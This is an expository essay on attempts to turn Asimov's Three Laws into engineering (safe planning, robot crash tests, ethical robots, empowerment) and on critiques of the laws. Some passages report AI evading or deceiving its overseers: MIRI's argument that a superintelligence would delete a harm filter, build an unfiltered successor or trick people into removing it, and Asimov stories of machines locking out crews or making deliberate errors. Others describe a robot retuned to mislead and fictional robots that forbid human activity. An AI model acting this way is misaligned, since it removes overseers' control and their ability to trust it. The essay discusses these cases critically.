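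The safety check takes little computing time. For each new action, that time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Finding a safe plan may still take much longer than finding any plan, and sometimes the search may never finish. The program is less certain to leave things tidy, because it plans the task first and the cleaning afterwards, so it can choose a method that makes a permanent mess when a clean one was available. Weld and Etzioni said this had not happened in the cases they had studied, probably because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible.

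These guarantees hold only if the program knows everything relevant at the start, nothing changes except through its own actions, and every action has exactly the predicted effect. Someone also has to write the constraints, and the program protects only what those constraints mention. If it replaced the contents of *paper.tex* with a blank page, the file would still exist and the constraint in the table would still hold.

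Weld and Etzioni left the inaction clause largely unsolved. They suggested extending each constraint to name the people it covers, so that the program would also try to stop Sam from deleting his files or would clean up after him. But the program does not know what Sam is trying to do, and might tidy away things he is still using. They expected users to find such vigilance extremely annoying. A program that applied the duty strictly might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

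Later researchers called this the problem of "side effects" and tried to solve it without the handwritten list. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak et al., 2025) describes several of their methods. Relative reachability penalises an AI system for making states of the world harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation is based on the system's own ability to achieve various other goals. A third method defines harm by comparing how well off a person is when the system acts with how well off they would be if it did not. Under methods like these, an irreversible deletion could count against the system even if nobody had thought to mention files.

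### Measuring the blow

A robot arm can do a much simpler kind of harm by hitting someone. *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007) starts from the requirement that an arm working directly with people must under no circumstances threaten its operator. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tested their own lightweight arm at a car crash-test facility to find out how dangerous it was.

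Harm in these tests meant injury as estimated from physical measurements. The measure most used in robotics at the time was the Head Injury Criterion, which car-safety researchers had developed from the acceleration of the head during a crash. For the interval between times *t*₁ and *t*₂ that gives the highest result, it is

HIC = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (average acceleration from *t*₁ to *t*₂)^2.5

The score must be calculated with acceleration in units of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, report that two earlier groups had used metres per second squared instead. Because of the exponent in the formula, this error alone multiplies the score by about 300 and makes a mild bump look disastrous. A measured definition of harm at least lets others find and correct such a mistake.

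Full crash tests were expensive, so the group built a simpler mechanical head that imitated a standard crash-test dummy's and used it to test other robots. These weighed between 15 and 2,500 kilograms, according to DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007). Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues concluded that, by the car industry's usual indices, a robot moving not much faster than 2 metres per second, a very brisk walk, could not become dangerous to a head that was free to move, whatever the robot's mass.

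It seems odd that a robot of two and a half tonnes should be hardly worse than one a person could lift, but a simple model explains it. Treat the robot as a mass *M* moving at speed *v*, the head as a mass *m* that can move freely, and the contact between them as a spring of stiffness *k*. The greatest force on the head is then

*F* = *v*√(*kμ*), where *μ* = *Mm*/(*M* + *m*)

If the head weighs 5 kilograms, *μ* is 3.75 for a 15-kilogram robot and 4.99 for a 2,500-kilogram robot. The second robot is about 167 times as heavy, but at the same speed its peak force is only 15 per cent higher, whereas doubling the speed doubles the force. Once the robot is much heavier than the head, the head bounces away at a speed that depends on how fast the robot was going.

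The reassuring result depends on the head being free to move. If the head is against a wall, it has to stop the whole robot, so *M* replaces *μ* in the formula. The force from the heavier robot is then about 13 times the force from the lighter one. A factory that relied on the result for free heads would therefore have to make sure that nobody could get trapped.

The Head Injury Criterion also turned out to be the wrong measure for robots. It mainly measures brain injury in car crashes, where speeds are much higher. No robot in the DLR tests reached its danger thresholds, but Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger pointed out in *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that typical robot speeds are high enough to break bones in the face. The researchers therefore proposed using the force needed to fracture a bone and the compression of the chest instead,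 as Park, Haddadin and Albu-Schäffer (2011) later explained.

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2008) also reported that even detecting a collision instantly would not reduce the injury scores for a very rigid impact to the head, at least for an arm with moving parts about as heavy as those they had tested. Such a blow is probably over before the motors can slow the arm, so a robot that detected the harm and tried to stop would be too late. The designer has to limit the speed beforehand or make the arm softer.

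This work has reached practice more directly than the other three projects. In *The "DLR Crash Report"*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2009) checked earlier results with the German Automobile Club's standard equipment and worked towards a common test procedure. *Injury Biomechanics and Safety*, a research page from the Technical University of Munich, reports that findings from this research go continuously to the groups that write robot safety standards.

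ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. One part is for manufacturers, and the other is for whoever installs the robot in a workplace. The revision added guidance on shared workspaces from an earlier document, ISO/TS 15066, which limits force and pressure for different regions of the body. Those limits relate to the onset of pain, so they are stricter than limits based on broken bones. If an application allows contact between people and a moving robot, the installer must assess where contact could happen and keep it within suitable limits. Otherwise the robot must stop or keep its distance when people come near.

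A robot arm can comply with all this without any concept of a human being, because engineers have assessed the possible injuries in advance and set its speed, padding and motor force accordingly. The assessment must include whatever the robot is holding, since even a gentle push can injure someone if the robot is holding a knife. It covers only harm the robot might do by touching someone, so force limits, like fences, do nothing to satisfy the inaction clause.

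### A robot that looks ahead

The inaction clause requires a robot to notice when someone else is in danger. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small robot that could do this in one carefully arranged situation. Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, also helped to draft a British list of principles for roboticists. His team did not aim to build a robot that obeyed the Three Laws, and remarked that nobody had seriously proposed one.

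The robot carries a simulator, which the team calls a consequence engine, that models the robot, its surroundings and anyone else nearby. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates each possible next action and scores the danger to the robot and to the person separately, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In the team's example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and the robot has four choices.

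| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |

The robot then uses a short rule to choose an action. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. In the table, the person's score is 4 if the robot goes ahead right and 10 for each of the other three actions, so the robot goes ahead right and bumps into the person.

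As in the rescue in *Robbie*, the robot accepts a small harm to prevent a large one. The First Law provides no way to compare harms, so Winfield and his colleagues scored a low-speed collision as 4 and a fall as 10. The robot's apparent moral judgement consists of choosing the lowest of the scores its designers assigned.

The team ran the experiments with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the consequence engine. Robot H played the human and could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres, and the hole, a square with 60-centimetre sides, existed only in the software. Every half second, a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 actions A could take. It could do this because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time.

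In a first set of runs, without H, A got past the hole every time. In the second set, H headed straight for the hole. A began on its usual route, but when the simulation predicted that H would fall in, A turned aside and drove into H's path. H's obstacle avoidance then made it swerve away, and A went on to its goal. A rescued H in every run, but the team does not give the number of runs for either set.

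The third set of trials added another "human", H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A saved both in three (9 per cent), only one in sixteen and neither in fourteen, so it saved at least one about 58 per cent of the time. In some of the failures, A tried to reach both robots, lost time and arrived too late for either.

A's indecision resembles Speedy's in *Runaround*, and the mechanism is similar. Winfield's team used potential functions, one drawing A towards its goal and a stronger one drawing it towards a robot in danger. When two robots were in equal danger, the pulls towards them were equal. A's successes came from chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same moment or from exactly the same place, and A sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other. Such small differences could not have freed Speedy, because his balance was stable.

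Winfield and his colleagues could easily have broken the tie, for example by making A always save the robot on the left. They chose not to because they thought such a rule needed an ethical justification and was not a matter for engineers alone. The decision was sensible, but it shows that the First Law gives no guidance when a robot can save only one of two people.

Winfield (2014) wrote on his blog that the robot appeared, remarkably, to implement Asimov's First and Third Laws. He did not claim that it was ethical in a sense philosophers would accept. The Second Law was missing because nobody gave A any orders. The setup was also limited. An overhead tracking system gave A the position of everything in the arena, the hole never moved, and the only possible harms were falling into it and colliding. A assumed that H would continue in a straight line, whereas real people hesitate, change direction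 and sometimes already know about the hole.

Winfield later criticized relying on this approach. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield described a robot that helped a player in a guessing game for money. The player was another small robot, as in the earlier experiments. To help, the first robot had to have the right answer, predict what the player would do and take into account that the player's goal was to win. A trivial change to how it valued the outcomes was enough to make it compete with the player or mislead it.

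Vanderelst and Winfield argued that this weakness is unavoidable, because any robot that can protect people must understand what hurts them, and others can use that understanding for a different purpose. They considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but doubted that this would deter determined designers or hackers. They concluded that preventing misuse is beyond engineering and requires law, and claimed that without such laws, work on ethical robots would increase the risk of harm.

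The experiment shows that somebody who can change a robot's program can easily undo its good behaviour, but not that ethical robots make harmful ones more common. Companies have other reasons to build machines that predict what people will do, including navigation and sales, so the dangerous ability would probably exist anyway. The objection defeats only the hope that rules inside the machine could protect people from its owner or manufacturer.

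Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to give actual robots even limited moral principles, including the Bristol work. More recent projects often write the rules in ordinary English and give them to a language model, which avoids having to score every outcome by hand but creates new problems.

### Keeping people's options open

The projects so far all depend on somebody listing what can go wrong, such as a lost file, a broken bone or a fall. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) wanted a single quantity that a robot could calculate in situations nobody had foreseen. They doubted that a robot could apply a word like "harm", since even lawyers argue about what it covers. They proposed empowerment instead, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect what it senses afterwards.

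The idea behind it is that most disasters, such as being killed, trapped or knocked unconscious, limit what a person can do and how much difference their actions make. A robot that kept a person's empowerment high would therefore tend to protect them from all three, even if nobody had described these dangers to it.

For a person in situation *r*, let *A* stand for the action they might take next and *S* for what they would sense as a result. Their empowerment is

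*E*(*r*) = max *I*(*S*; *A* | *r*)

The letter *I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits you learn about the result by knowing the action. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so it depends on what the person could do, not what they are likely to do. The same calculation works for a series of actions. If each series leads to one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. Random interference lowers the figure, because a person has less control when their actions have unpredictable effects.

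One of Salge and Polani's simulations involves a laser beam that a person cannot cross. The robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why it would do so. A person in a corridor has time for two moves, each a step left, a step right or a pause. Without the beam, they could end up in any of five places. The beam crosses the corridor immediately to their right.

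| Where the robot is | Places the person can reach | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Far away | 3 (here and two to the left) | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |
| Immediately to the person's left | 1 (here) | log₂ 1 = 0 |
| In an alcove, blocking the laser | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 |

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will move into the alcove. It will also avoid standing immediately to the person's left, since that would pin them against the beam, although it has no rule about getting in the way. If the person were three steps from the beam, they could reach five places whether or not the robot blocked the laser, so it would have no reason to do so. In Salge and Polani's simulation, too, standing in front of the laser became valuable only when the person was close enough to cross.

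They propose three versions of the measure, each corresponding loosely to one of Asimov's laws. Human empowerment, as in the corridor, replaces the First Law and covers both halves of it, because the robot has the same reason to remove an obstacle as to avoid becoming one. The robot's own empowerment replaces the Third Law, since a broken robot has none. The Second Law is replaced by a measure of how much the person's actions can affect what the robot senses. A robot that keeps this high will stay within the person's influence and respond to them consistently. The person can then learn to direct it by gesture, although this falls far short of the robot obeying a spoken order.

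Combining the three raises the old problem of ranking. If human empowerment always came first, the robot would hardly ever consider anything else, because it could nearly always increase human empowerment slightly. Salge and Polani describe a computer game in which a companion character instead acted on a weighted sum of the three. When enemies attacked, it saved itself first, while the player took minor damage, and then rescued the player. Asimov's ranking forbids this, but the player may well have been better off losing a little health and keeping a companion.

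Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone might be enough if the robot could look far enough ahead, because people will have fewer options later if their robots are broken or disobedient. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) reaches a similar structure through active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers. The robot starts with a First Law about people's well-being and learns from experience that obedience and self-preservation help it follow that law. The paper acknowledges that nobody is close to making this work beyond toy examples.

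The practical difficulties are considerable. The robot has to recognise a person, know what that person can do and sense, and predict the effects. The calculation grows very quickly with the number of possible actions and how far ahead the robot looks. But a robot that looks only a short way ahead will miss slow harms and may resist restrictions that are good for people in the long run. Salge and Polani give the example of environmental laws, which prevent later damage by limiting what people may do now.

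Even with perfect predictions, a person's empowerment is not the same as their well-being. Severe pain would not lower it if the person could still move and perceive as before. A railing at the edge of a cliff removes one possible outcome, so the robot could count it as a small loss. The measure also gives no special weight to what a person wants. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, had already warned that a system maximising empowerment will not seek out a desired state that offers few options. Such a robot could therefore work against someone who wants to be in bed asleep.

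Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, have since proved a more general version of this objection, showing that an assistant maximising empowerment can choose to give a person wide control over things that do not matter to them. For example, if the assistant can provide either a panel that opens any one of four doors (2 bits) or a panel that sets a lamp to any of 1,024 colours (10 bits), it will provide the lamp panel, even if the person only wants to leave the room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues favour measuring how likely people are to achieve each of the goals they might have, but somebody then has to decide which goals to include.

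The First Law protects every human being, but a robot that maximises empowerment has to be told whose empowerment to maximise. Yang and colleagues tested how this affects other people by simulating an assistant, its user and a bystander in small grids with walls and movable boxes. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of assistant abilities. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on its abilities. Sometimes it pushed boxes towards the place the bystander was trying to reach, then moved there itself and stayed.

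An assistant that worked out the user's goal and pursued it did no better. When it could also freeze the bystander, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts, compared with 27 per cent for the assistant maximising empowerment. In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues made an assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. That often helped the bystander, but the user achieved significantly less. The results show that an assistant can harm one person merely by trying to help another, but the percentages cannot be applied to homes or offices because the grids measured only five squares by five and the people in them were simple programs.

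### What counts as harm

All four projects succeeded by narrowing "harm" to something a machine or an engineer could test for. Weld and Etzioni's program would protect a user's files but would not respond if the user had a heart attack. An arm that complied with a force limit could still hand a child a bottle of bleach, and Winfield's robot would ignore any danger other than a hole or a collision. A robot guided by empowerment might detect the heart attack, but it would not count a painful injury as harm if the person's options remained intact. None of the four would have detected hurt feelings, the harm that causes the trouble in Asimov's *Liar!*.

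Narrowing a word in this way is ordinary engineering. A lift inspector certifies the cable and the brakes, not the passengers' happiness. Engineers have also learned things from the narrower definitions that they could not have learned from the First Law, such as that a robot's speed matters more than its mass when it hits a head that is free to move. They have made less progress with the inaction clause than with the ban on injury. Robots have acted on the inaction clause only in simulations and in an arena with an imaginary hole, and the rules that now govern factory arms deal with contact and leave rescue to people.

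Problems arise when someone tests a robot against the narrow definition but claims success under the broad one. The roboticist Robin Murphy gives an example in *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a post on the website of CRASAR, a rescue-robotics centre. A researcher told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people, but the robot was avoiding sources of heat. It would also have avoided a radiator, and it might have hit someone wearing a well-insulated coat.

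## The case against the laws as rules for machines

Engineers who reduced "harm" to lost files or broken bones treated the First Law as a goal they might reach gradually. Critics of this goal argue either that engineers cannot build a robot that follows the Three Laws or that they should not. The defence analyst P. W. Singer adds that some of the largest buyers of robots would not want one.

### Did Asimov offer the laws as a design?

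One defence of the laws is that they were only a plot device, which would make all this criticism unnecessary. The Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer kept hearing from readers who thought the laws were guiding research in artificial intelligence, and he replied in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (1991) that they were not. Singer (2009) listed the same point first among the laws' problems in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*. In the HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), the presenter Christoph Bartneck noted that Asimov had found the laws' limitations himself and used them to move his plots along, so nobody can accuse him of ignorance. Robin Murphy wrote on the website of CRASAR that she gets ill whenever a graduate student talks about designing robots to meet the Three Laws.

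This defence works for the stories, since an author who shows a rule going wrong is not recommending it. It does not cover Asimov's essays, where he defended the laws himself, or engineers who have adopted the laws as a goal, whatever he intended.

The stories may even have made the laws look better than they are. Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, observed that Asimov's characters treat any apparent breach as extraordinary. Readers come away thinking the laws fail only in the most improbable situations.

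### What researchers told McCauley

McCauley wondered whether Asimov had a point, and whether anyone in the field had seriously considered implementing the laws. He e-mailed a handful of researchers, and almost all of them answered. He published five of the replies on the University of Memphis' page *The 3 Laws of Robotics* and drew on the exchange in his paper *AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics* (2007). The paper argues against the idea that robots would rebel, calls for personal responsibility, and suggests ways to build safety constraints into intelligent robots. The replies came from people he had met or whose papers he knew, so they are informed opinions rather than a survey.

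James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University asked how anyone could encode "come to harm" in a computer that deals only with logical and numerical problems. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College said that most robots could not recognize a person by sight, and that this was the easiest concept they would need. He said they would also have to understand harm, intentions and themselves, and then predict the result of each possible action.

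Blank thought that the laws would be hard to impose even on a robot with all these abilities. Its behaviour would probably emerge from many simpler systems working together. If its makers gave it the laws in words, it would follow them about as well as people follow spoken rules. If they tried to build the laws into the hardware, they would not know what to change, just as no surgeon knows which neurons to adjust to stop someone committing crimes.

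David Bourne, also of Carnegie Mellon, accepted that a robot should check whether someone is in the way before it swings its arm. But the check may miss the danger, and looking is itself an action that may have consequences, so each check would need another check, without end. He concluded that nobody can be certain that an instruction is safe. Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California said that all roboticists know the laws but do not take them seriously enough to put them in a textbook. Real safety software is complex, spread across the system and hard to divide into ranked rules. She added that the general aims of the laws were a priority for any robot that interacts with people.

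Blank's first obstacle is much smaller than it was, because cars now carry equipment that detects pedestrians. Bourne's regress is real, but it applies to every safety precaution. It means that a precaution can't guarantee safety, though it can still be useful. A driver who looks before turning may still miss a cyclist but should look anyway, and Bourne recommended the same for robots.

Blank's dilemma has held up better, because Asimov's promise depended on the second option. In *Robbie*, it is mathematically impossible for a robot to harm a human, so the laws must be built into its brain, not just given to it as instructions. Singer quotes Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot took its name from Asimov's book, on why its robots did not follow the laws: "I can't build Asimov's laws in them."

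### "Human", "harm" and "inaction"

Kuffner's question about harm is part of a wider objection, which Clarke set out at length in his two-part article of 1993 and 1994. A rule restrains a machine only through the tests the machine uses to decide whether each word applies. If a word has no settled definition, somebody has to choose one, and that choice determines whom the rule protects.

Clarke's most worrying example is the word "human", which a manufacturer could define by skin colour, height or accent. In *Robots and Empire*, a character realises that the laws may therefore be "whatever those who design robots define them to be". Singer describes an Asimov story in which robots recognise only one group as human and carry out genocide while following the laws. A robot could also be mistaken for a human. In *Evidence* (1946), a robot runs for public office as a man, and his opponent cannot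 expose him by his behaviour because a robot that keeps the laws acts like a very good person.

Whether an act counts as "harm" depends partly on who does it. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, gave McCauley the example of a child about to do something dangerous. A parent who forcibly restrains the child is behaving well, but people might regard the same act as harmful if a stranger did it. Robots in a nursery or a prison would constantly face such cases.

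"Inaction" has no obvious limit, since at any moment a robot is not doing almost everything it could do. Sawyer's *Robot Ethics* (2007), an editorial for the journal *Science*, cites Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots that must protect people forbid them almost every activity in case someone gets hurt.

People manage with vague words all the time. The law of negligence depends on "reasonable care", yet courts can convict a driver who ran a red light without settling the borderline cases. A robot can also stop for anything that might be a person. It will sometimes stop for a shop dummy, but this delays it by only a few seconds. An honest manufacturer does not need a perfect definition of "human" to make a robot that avoids hitting people.

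Erring on the safe side does not work for the inaction clause. A robot that prevented everything that might be harmful would not let a child climb a tree, and the more broadly it defined harm, the more it would resemble Williamson's robots. Caution also does not help against a manufacturer who deliberately leaves some people out. The objection from meaning is therefore fairly weak against a narrow ban on injury, but strong against the duty to rescue and against any hope that the laws could restrain the person who programs them.

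Courts also settle vague cases after the event, with time to hear both sides, whereas a robot must decide before it moves. The University of Wisconsin lecture slide *Asimov's Laws in 1942* states that laws are always ambiguous and need judges.

### Clarke's extra laws

Clarke also found that the behaviour of Asimov's robots depends on rules that Asimov never listed. Clarke wrote them out and added them to the Three Laws and the Zeroth Law.

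| Clarke's addition | Why he needed it |
|---|---|
| A robot may act only if its actions are subject to the laws | The promise in *Robbie* that a faulty robot stops before it can do harm requires something to stop it |
| A robot must obey robots placed above it, unless a higher law forbids this | One robot cannot otherwise supervise others without a human ordering each of them to obey |
| A robot must protect the robots placed above it, ahead of itself | A team may depend on its overseer |
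| A robot must carry out the duties for which it was programmed | The owner would otherwise have to keep repeating instructions |
| A robot may not help to design or make a robot that is not subject to the laws | Robots that build robots could otherwise produce unrestrained ones |

The additions raise further problems. If robots command other robots, somebody must decide who can overrule the robot at the top. Clarke thought a stable arrangement would need checks and balances like those of a government. Asimov does not seem to have considered whether the laws still operate in a robot told to do nothing until called. If they do not, an intruder could tell a robot guard to wait and then attack the person it was guarding.

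Clarke thought that even the longer list would not always produce good behaviour. A usable set would have to come from ethics and politics as well as engineering, and the process would probably produce generalities that nobody could program. He concluded that a set of rules cannot reliably constrain robots.

That conclusion goes further than Clarke's evidence. Building regulations run to hundreds of pages and still make buildings safer, so the need for more than three rules does not show that rules fail. Weld and Etzioni's file-protecting program followed its rule reliably, as long as their assumptions about the small environment it worked in held. Clarke is more convincing when he argues that the laws are not enough on their own. A robot also needs sensors, a vocabulary and a way of predicting consequences, and an inspector must be able to tell whether it still has the laws.

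He also noted that values change over time, while a robot's values may be scattered through its software and hard to replace. A later society that cared more about animals, which the laws do not mention, might struggle to alter the robots it had inherited.

### Harm on both sides

The ranking settles conflicts between the laws, but many of the hardest conflicts arise within the First Law. Winfield's robot faced one when two other robots were heading for the hole. The First Law also protects attackers, so a robot may have to restrain a victim who is fighting back. Almost any action carries some risk to somebody, so a robot that allowed no risk could hardly act, yet the inaction clause forbids it to stand by while a human comes to harm.

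When harms conflict, Asimov's later robots weigh them. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), harm caused by acting generally counts for more than harm allowed by inaction, and an advanced robot facing two equally bad options picks one unpredictably and sticks to it. That would have stopped Winfield's robot from dithering, and a random choice at least gives everyone in danger the same chance. In another story, the robots cannot judge talent or usefulness quickly enough to act, so they count the people at risk.

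Counting is not enough when the harms differ in size and likelihood. Suppose a robot vehicle can swerve, with a 90 per cent chance of breaking Ann's wrist, or carry on, with a 1 per cent chance of killing Ben. Let *w* be the badness of a broken wrist and *d* the badness of a death. A robot that minimises expected harm will swerve when

0.01*d* > 0.9*w*, which means *d* > 90*w*

The robot carries on if the programmer decided that a death was as bad as 50 broken wrists, but swerves if the programmer chose 200. The First Law contains no instruction about probabilities, so the programmer has made the moral decision, as Winfield's team did with its danger scores.

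Weighing harms also exposes a robot to blackmail. Clarke imagines someone who threatens to kill himself unless a robot hurts another person. A robot with an absolute ban on injury, and no inaction clause, could refuse without comparing the harms. A robot that weighs them might decide that a broken arm is better than a death, and obey.

The later robots therefore answer the objection only by giving up the First Law as a prohibition. The law becomes one heavily weighted consideration among others, and a big enough benefit can outweigh it. People have no agreed formula for these choices either, so a robot that handled them imperfectly might still be worth having. But its makers could not truthfully claim that it would never injure anyone.

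### Orders from anybody

The Second Law requires a robot to obey "human beings", without specifying which ones. Clarke points out that an owner has no special authority. An owner could order a robot to ignore strangers, but a stranger could then cancel that order. Singer asks whether he really wants Osama bin Laden to be able to order his robot around.

The First Law blocks malicious orders only when the robot expects them to injure someone. If a passer-by told a delivery robot to hand over its parcels, the robot would have to comply, because nobody would get hurt. It would also have to obey an order to drive into a canal.

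Honest mistakes may cause more trouble than malice. Bourne told McCauley that the ranking of the laws resembles a military chain of command, which assumes that the officer knows more than the private. People who program robots often know less than they think. Most robots are therefore built to reject commands to move faster or push harder than their design allows, and Bourne approved of this. Ordinary robots are already better for departing from Asimov's order of priorities in this respect.

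This objection is the easiest to answer. Computers have long distinguished authorised users from everyone else, and a robot could do the same while still protecting all people from injury. A password would stop both the parcel thief and the intruder who tells the guard to wait.

Asimov tried a more ambitious test of authority in *That Thou Art Mindful of Him* (1974), where robots must obey humans who are "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order. One robot decides that the robot beside it is the fittest human it knows. A password is a cruder test, but a robot cannot pass it by reasoning that it is fit to give orders. Access control still does not stop an owner from using an obedient robot to spy on the neighbours.

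### Robots that might deserve better

The objections so far are that the laws protect people too little or too clumsily. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, objected instead to what the laws would do to certain robots. She based her case on Asimov's own story *The Bicentennial Man* (1976) in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, a paper first presented in 2005 and published in a journal in 2008.

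Andrew, the robot in the story, makes works of art, earns money and wins his freedom in court. But he remains subject to the laws, and he has no right to refuse when two young men order him to take himself apart for their amusement. A member of the family he once served arrives in time to stop them. Andrew eventually arranges his own death so that the world will recognise him as human. Anderson thinks Asimov was rejecting his own laws as a basis for machine ethics.

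Her argument covers two cases. In the first, Andrew has the characteristics that philosophers have thought necessary for moral standing, such as feeling, self-awareness and reason. The Second Law is then wrong because it makes such a being a slave. In the second, Andrew has no moral standing, but the laws are still unsatisfactory. She adapts Immanuel Kant's view that people should not be cruel to animals because such cruelty makes them harder towards other people. Bullying a robot that looks and talks like a person might have the same effect.

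Sloman, who reached a similar verdict, told McCauley that he had always thought the laws "pretty silly" and a form of "racialism or speciesism". He saw no reason to subject a robot to different ethical rules from a person if it was as intelligent, had lived as long and had as many friends and dependants. He said people should ask whether engineers ought to implement the laws before asking whether they could, and he thought implementing them would be unethical in some cases. Chris Stokes, quoted in Mind Matters (2019), extended the complaint to the Third Law, which he believed would create a permanent underclass.

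Making a welding arm obey does not wrong it, because it feels nothing. A manufacturer could therefore reply that it will build only machines that clearly lack feelings, and no robots like Andrew, but people would need to know which machines those are. Anderson says that this judgement will be particularly difficult. She recommended starting with a program that advises people on ethical dilemmas, because developers can build an adviser without first settling its moral status. In a later interview, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues discuss the longer-term aim of autonomous ethical machines that do not rely on preloaded, ranked laws.

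She is right in her first branch that a rule letting any passer-by destroy a robot is indefensible if the robot has interests of its own. Her second branch applies to more machines but is less secure, because it depends on a factual claim about how people behave that Kant asserted without testing. Even if he was right, the remedy might be a law against bullying robots rather than different instructions for the robots.

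### Machines more capable than their makers

Sloman expected intelligent machines to be less likely than people to act out of greed, nationalism or religious intolerance, because they would have better goals to pursue. The Singularity Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2000 to work on safe advanced AI, did not think anyone could count on that, or that the Three Laws would help.

The Singularity Institute's "3 Laws Unsafe" website accompanied the release of the film *I, Robot* in July 2004. Boing Boing (2004) carried a notice from the institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson, on the day the film opened. The site was to offer articles, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list. In the institute's press release, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), Emerson called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous" and said the institute wanted instead to create a mind that was "humane in nature".

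The press release states this position without arguing for it. AcceleratingFuture's *Asimov Laws* (2004), a short encyclopedia-style entry, had made a fuller case two months earlier. It calls the laws adversarial because they are based on the idea that making an AI friendly is like coercing a hostile human. It also objects that the laws look simple only to people, who already understand words such as "harm", and that a programmer would have to supply the enormous complexity behind the laws.

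The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* sets out the argument for a superintelligence, a machine much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Suppose its designers give it a goal and then add a filter that cancels harmful actions. The machine will correctly identify the filter as an obstacle to its goal. It might delete the filter, build a second machine without one, or trick people into removing it. The designers should expect it to get around any further safeguards too, because it is more ingenious than they are.

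They could instead make avoiding harm part of the machine's goal, so that it has no incentive to get around the requirement. But harm is difficult to define. If it is defined as human pain, the machine could meet the goal by rewiring people so that they cannot feel pain. The Wisconsin slide compares such a machine to a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes.

The first half of this argument does not apply to Asimov's laws, because they are not a filter on top of a robot's real desires. As McCauley reminded his correspondents, Asimov imagined them embedded so deeply in the brain that the robot could not break them. The second half does apply, and Asimov had written stories about it. In *Reason* (1941), a robot shuts the human crew out of a control room because it can hold an energy beam steadier than they can. In *The Evitable Conflict*, the machines that run the world's economy make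 deliberate errors so that people will go on believing they are needed. The robot and the machines are following the First Law, and in both stories people lose control without noticing or without being able to object.

MIRI's case assumes that a superintelligence will follow its exact specification and ignore what its designers meant. A machine that had learned language from people might know that nobody wants to be rewired, which weakens MIRI's example. It weakens the broader argument less, because knowing what people mean by "harm" would not by itself make the machine act on that meaning.

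The institute's alternative has the same weakness as the laws. "Humane" is no easier to define than "harm", and a mistake in specifying a humane mind could be just as serious. The campaign gave good reasons to distrust a short list of prohibitions for a machine that can outthink its makers, but it did not show that its alternative was safer. Its argument also barely applies to a warehouse robot that cannot rewrite its own software.

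### Robots meant to harm

Singer considered military demand a more important obstacle than any of these. The armed forces funded much of the research in robotics, and he argued that they wanted the opposite of each law: robots that could kill, would not obey just any human and did not care about their own survival. The Reaper drone, for example, can carry Hellfire missiles, and the tracked robot MAARS can carry a machine gun.

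He is right about the First Law, but he overstates the conflict with the other two. Armies, like any other owner, could deal with the Second Law by restricting who may give orders. The Third Law does not stop a robot from going on a dangerous mission, because obeying orders ranks above self-preservation. A bomb-disposal robot that avoided needless damage on the way to the bomb would save its owners money.

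Armed forces want robots that injure enemy fighters and spare everyone else, so even the First Law partly matches their aims. MIRI notes that the United States Department of Defense hired the roboticist Ronald Arkin to design a system for ensuring ethical behaviour in autonomous battlefield robots. Such a system would need a rule against harm with exceptions for certain people. This raises Clarke's fear about definitions again, although here the armed forces want those people excluded.

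A human crew operates a Reaper by remote control and decides when to fire, so the drone is no more disobeying a law of robotics than a rifle is. An armed robot that selected its own targets would be a much clearer counter-example.

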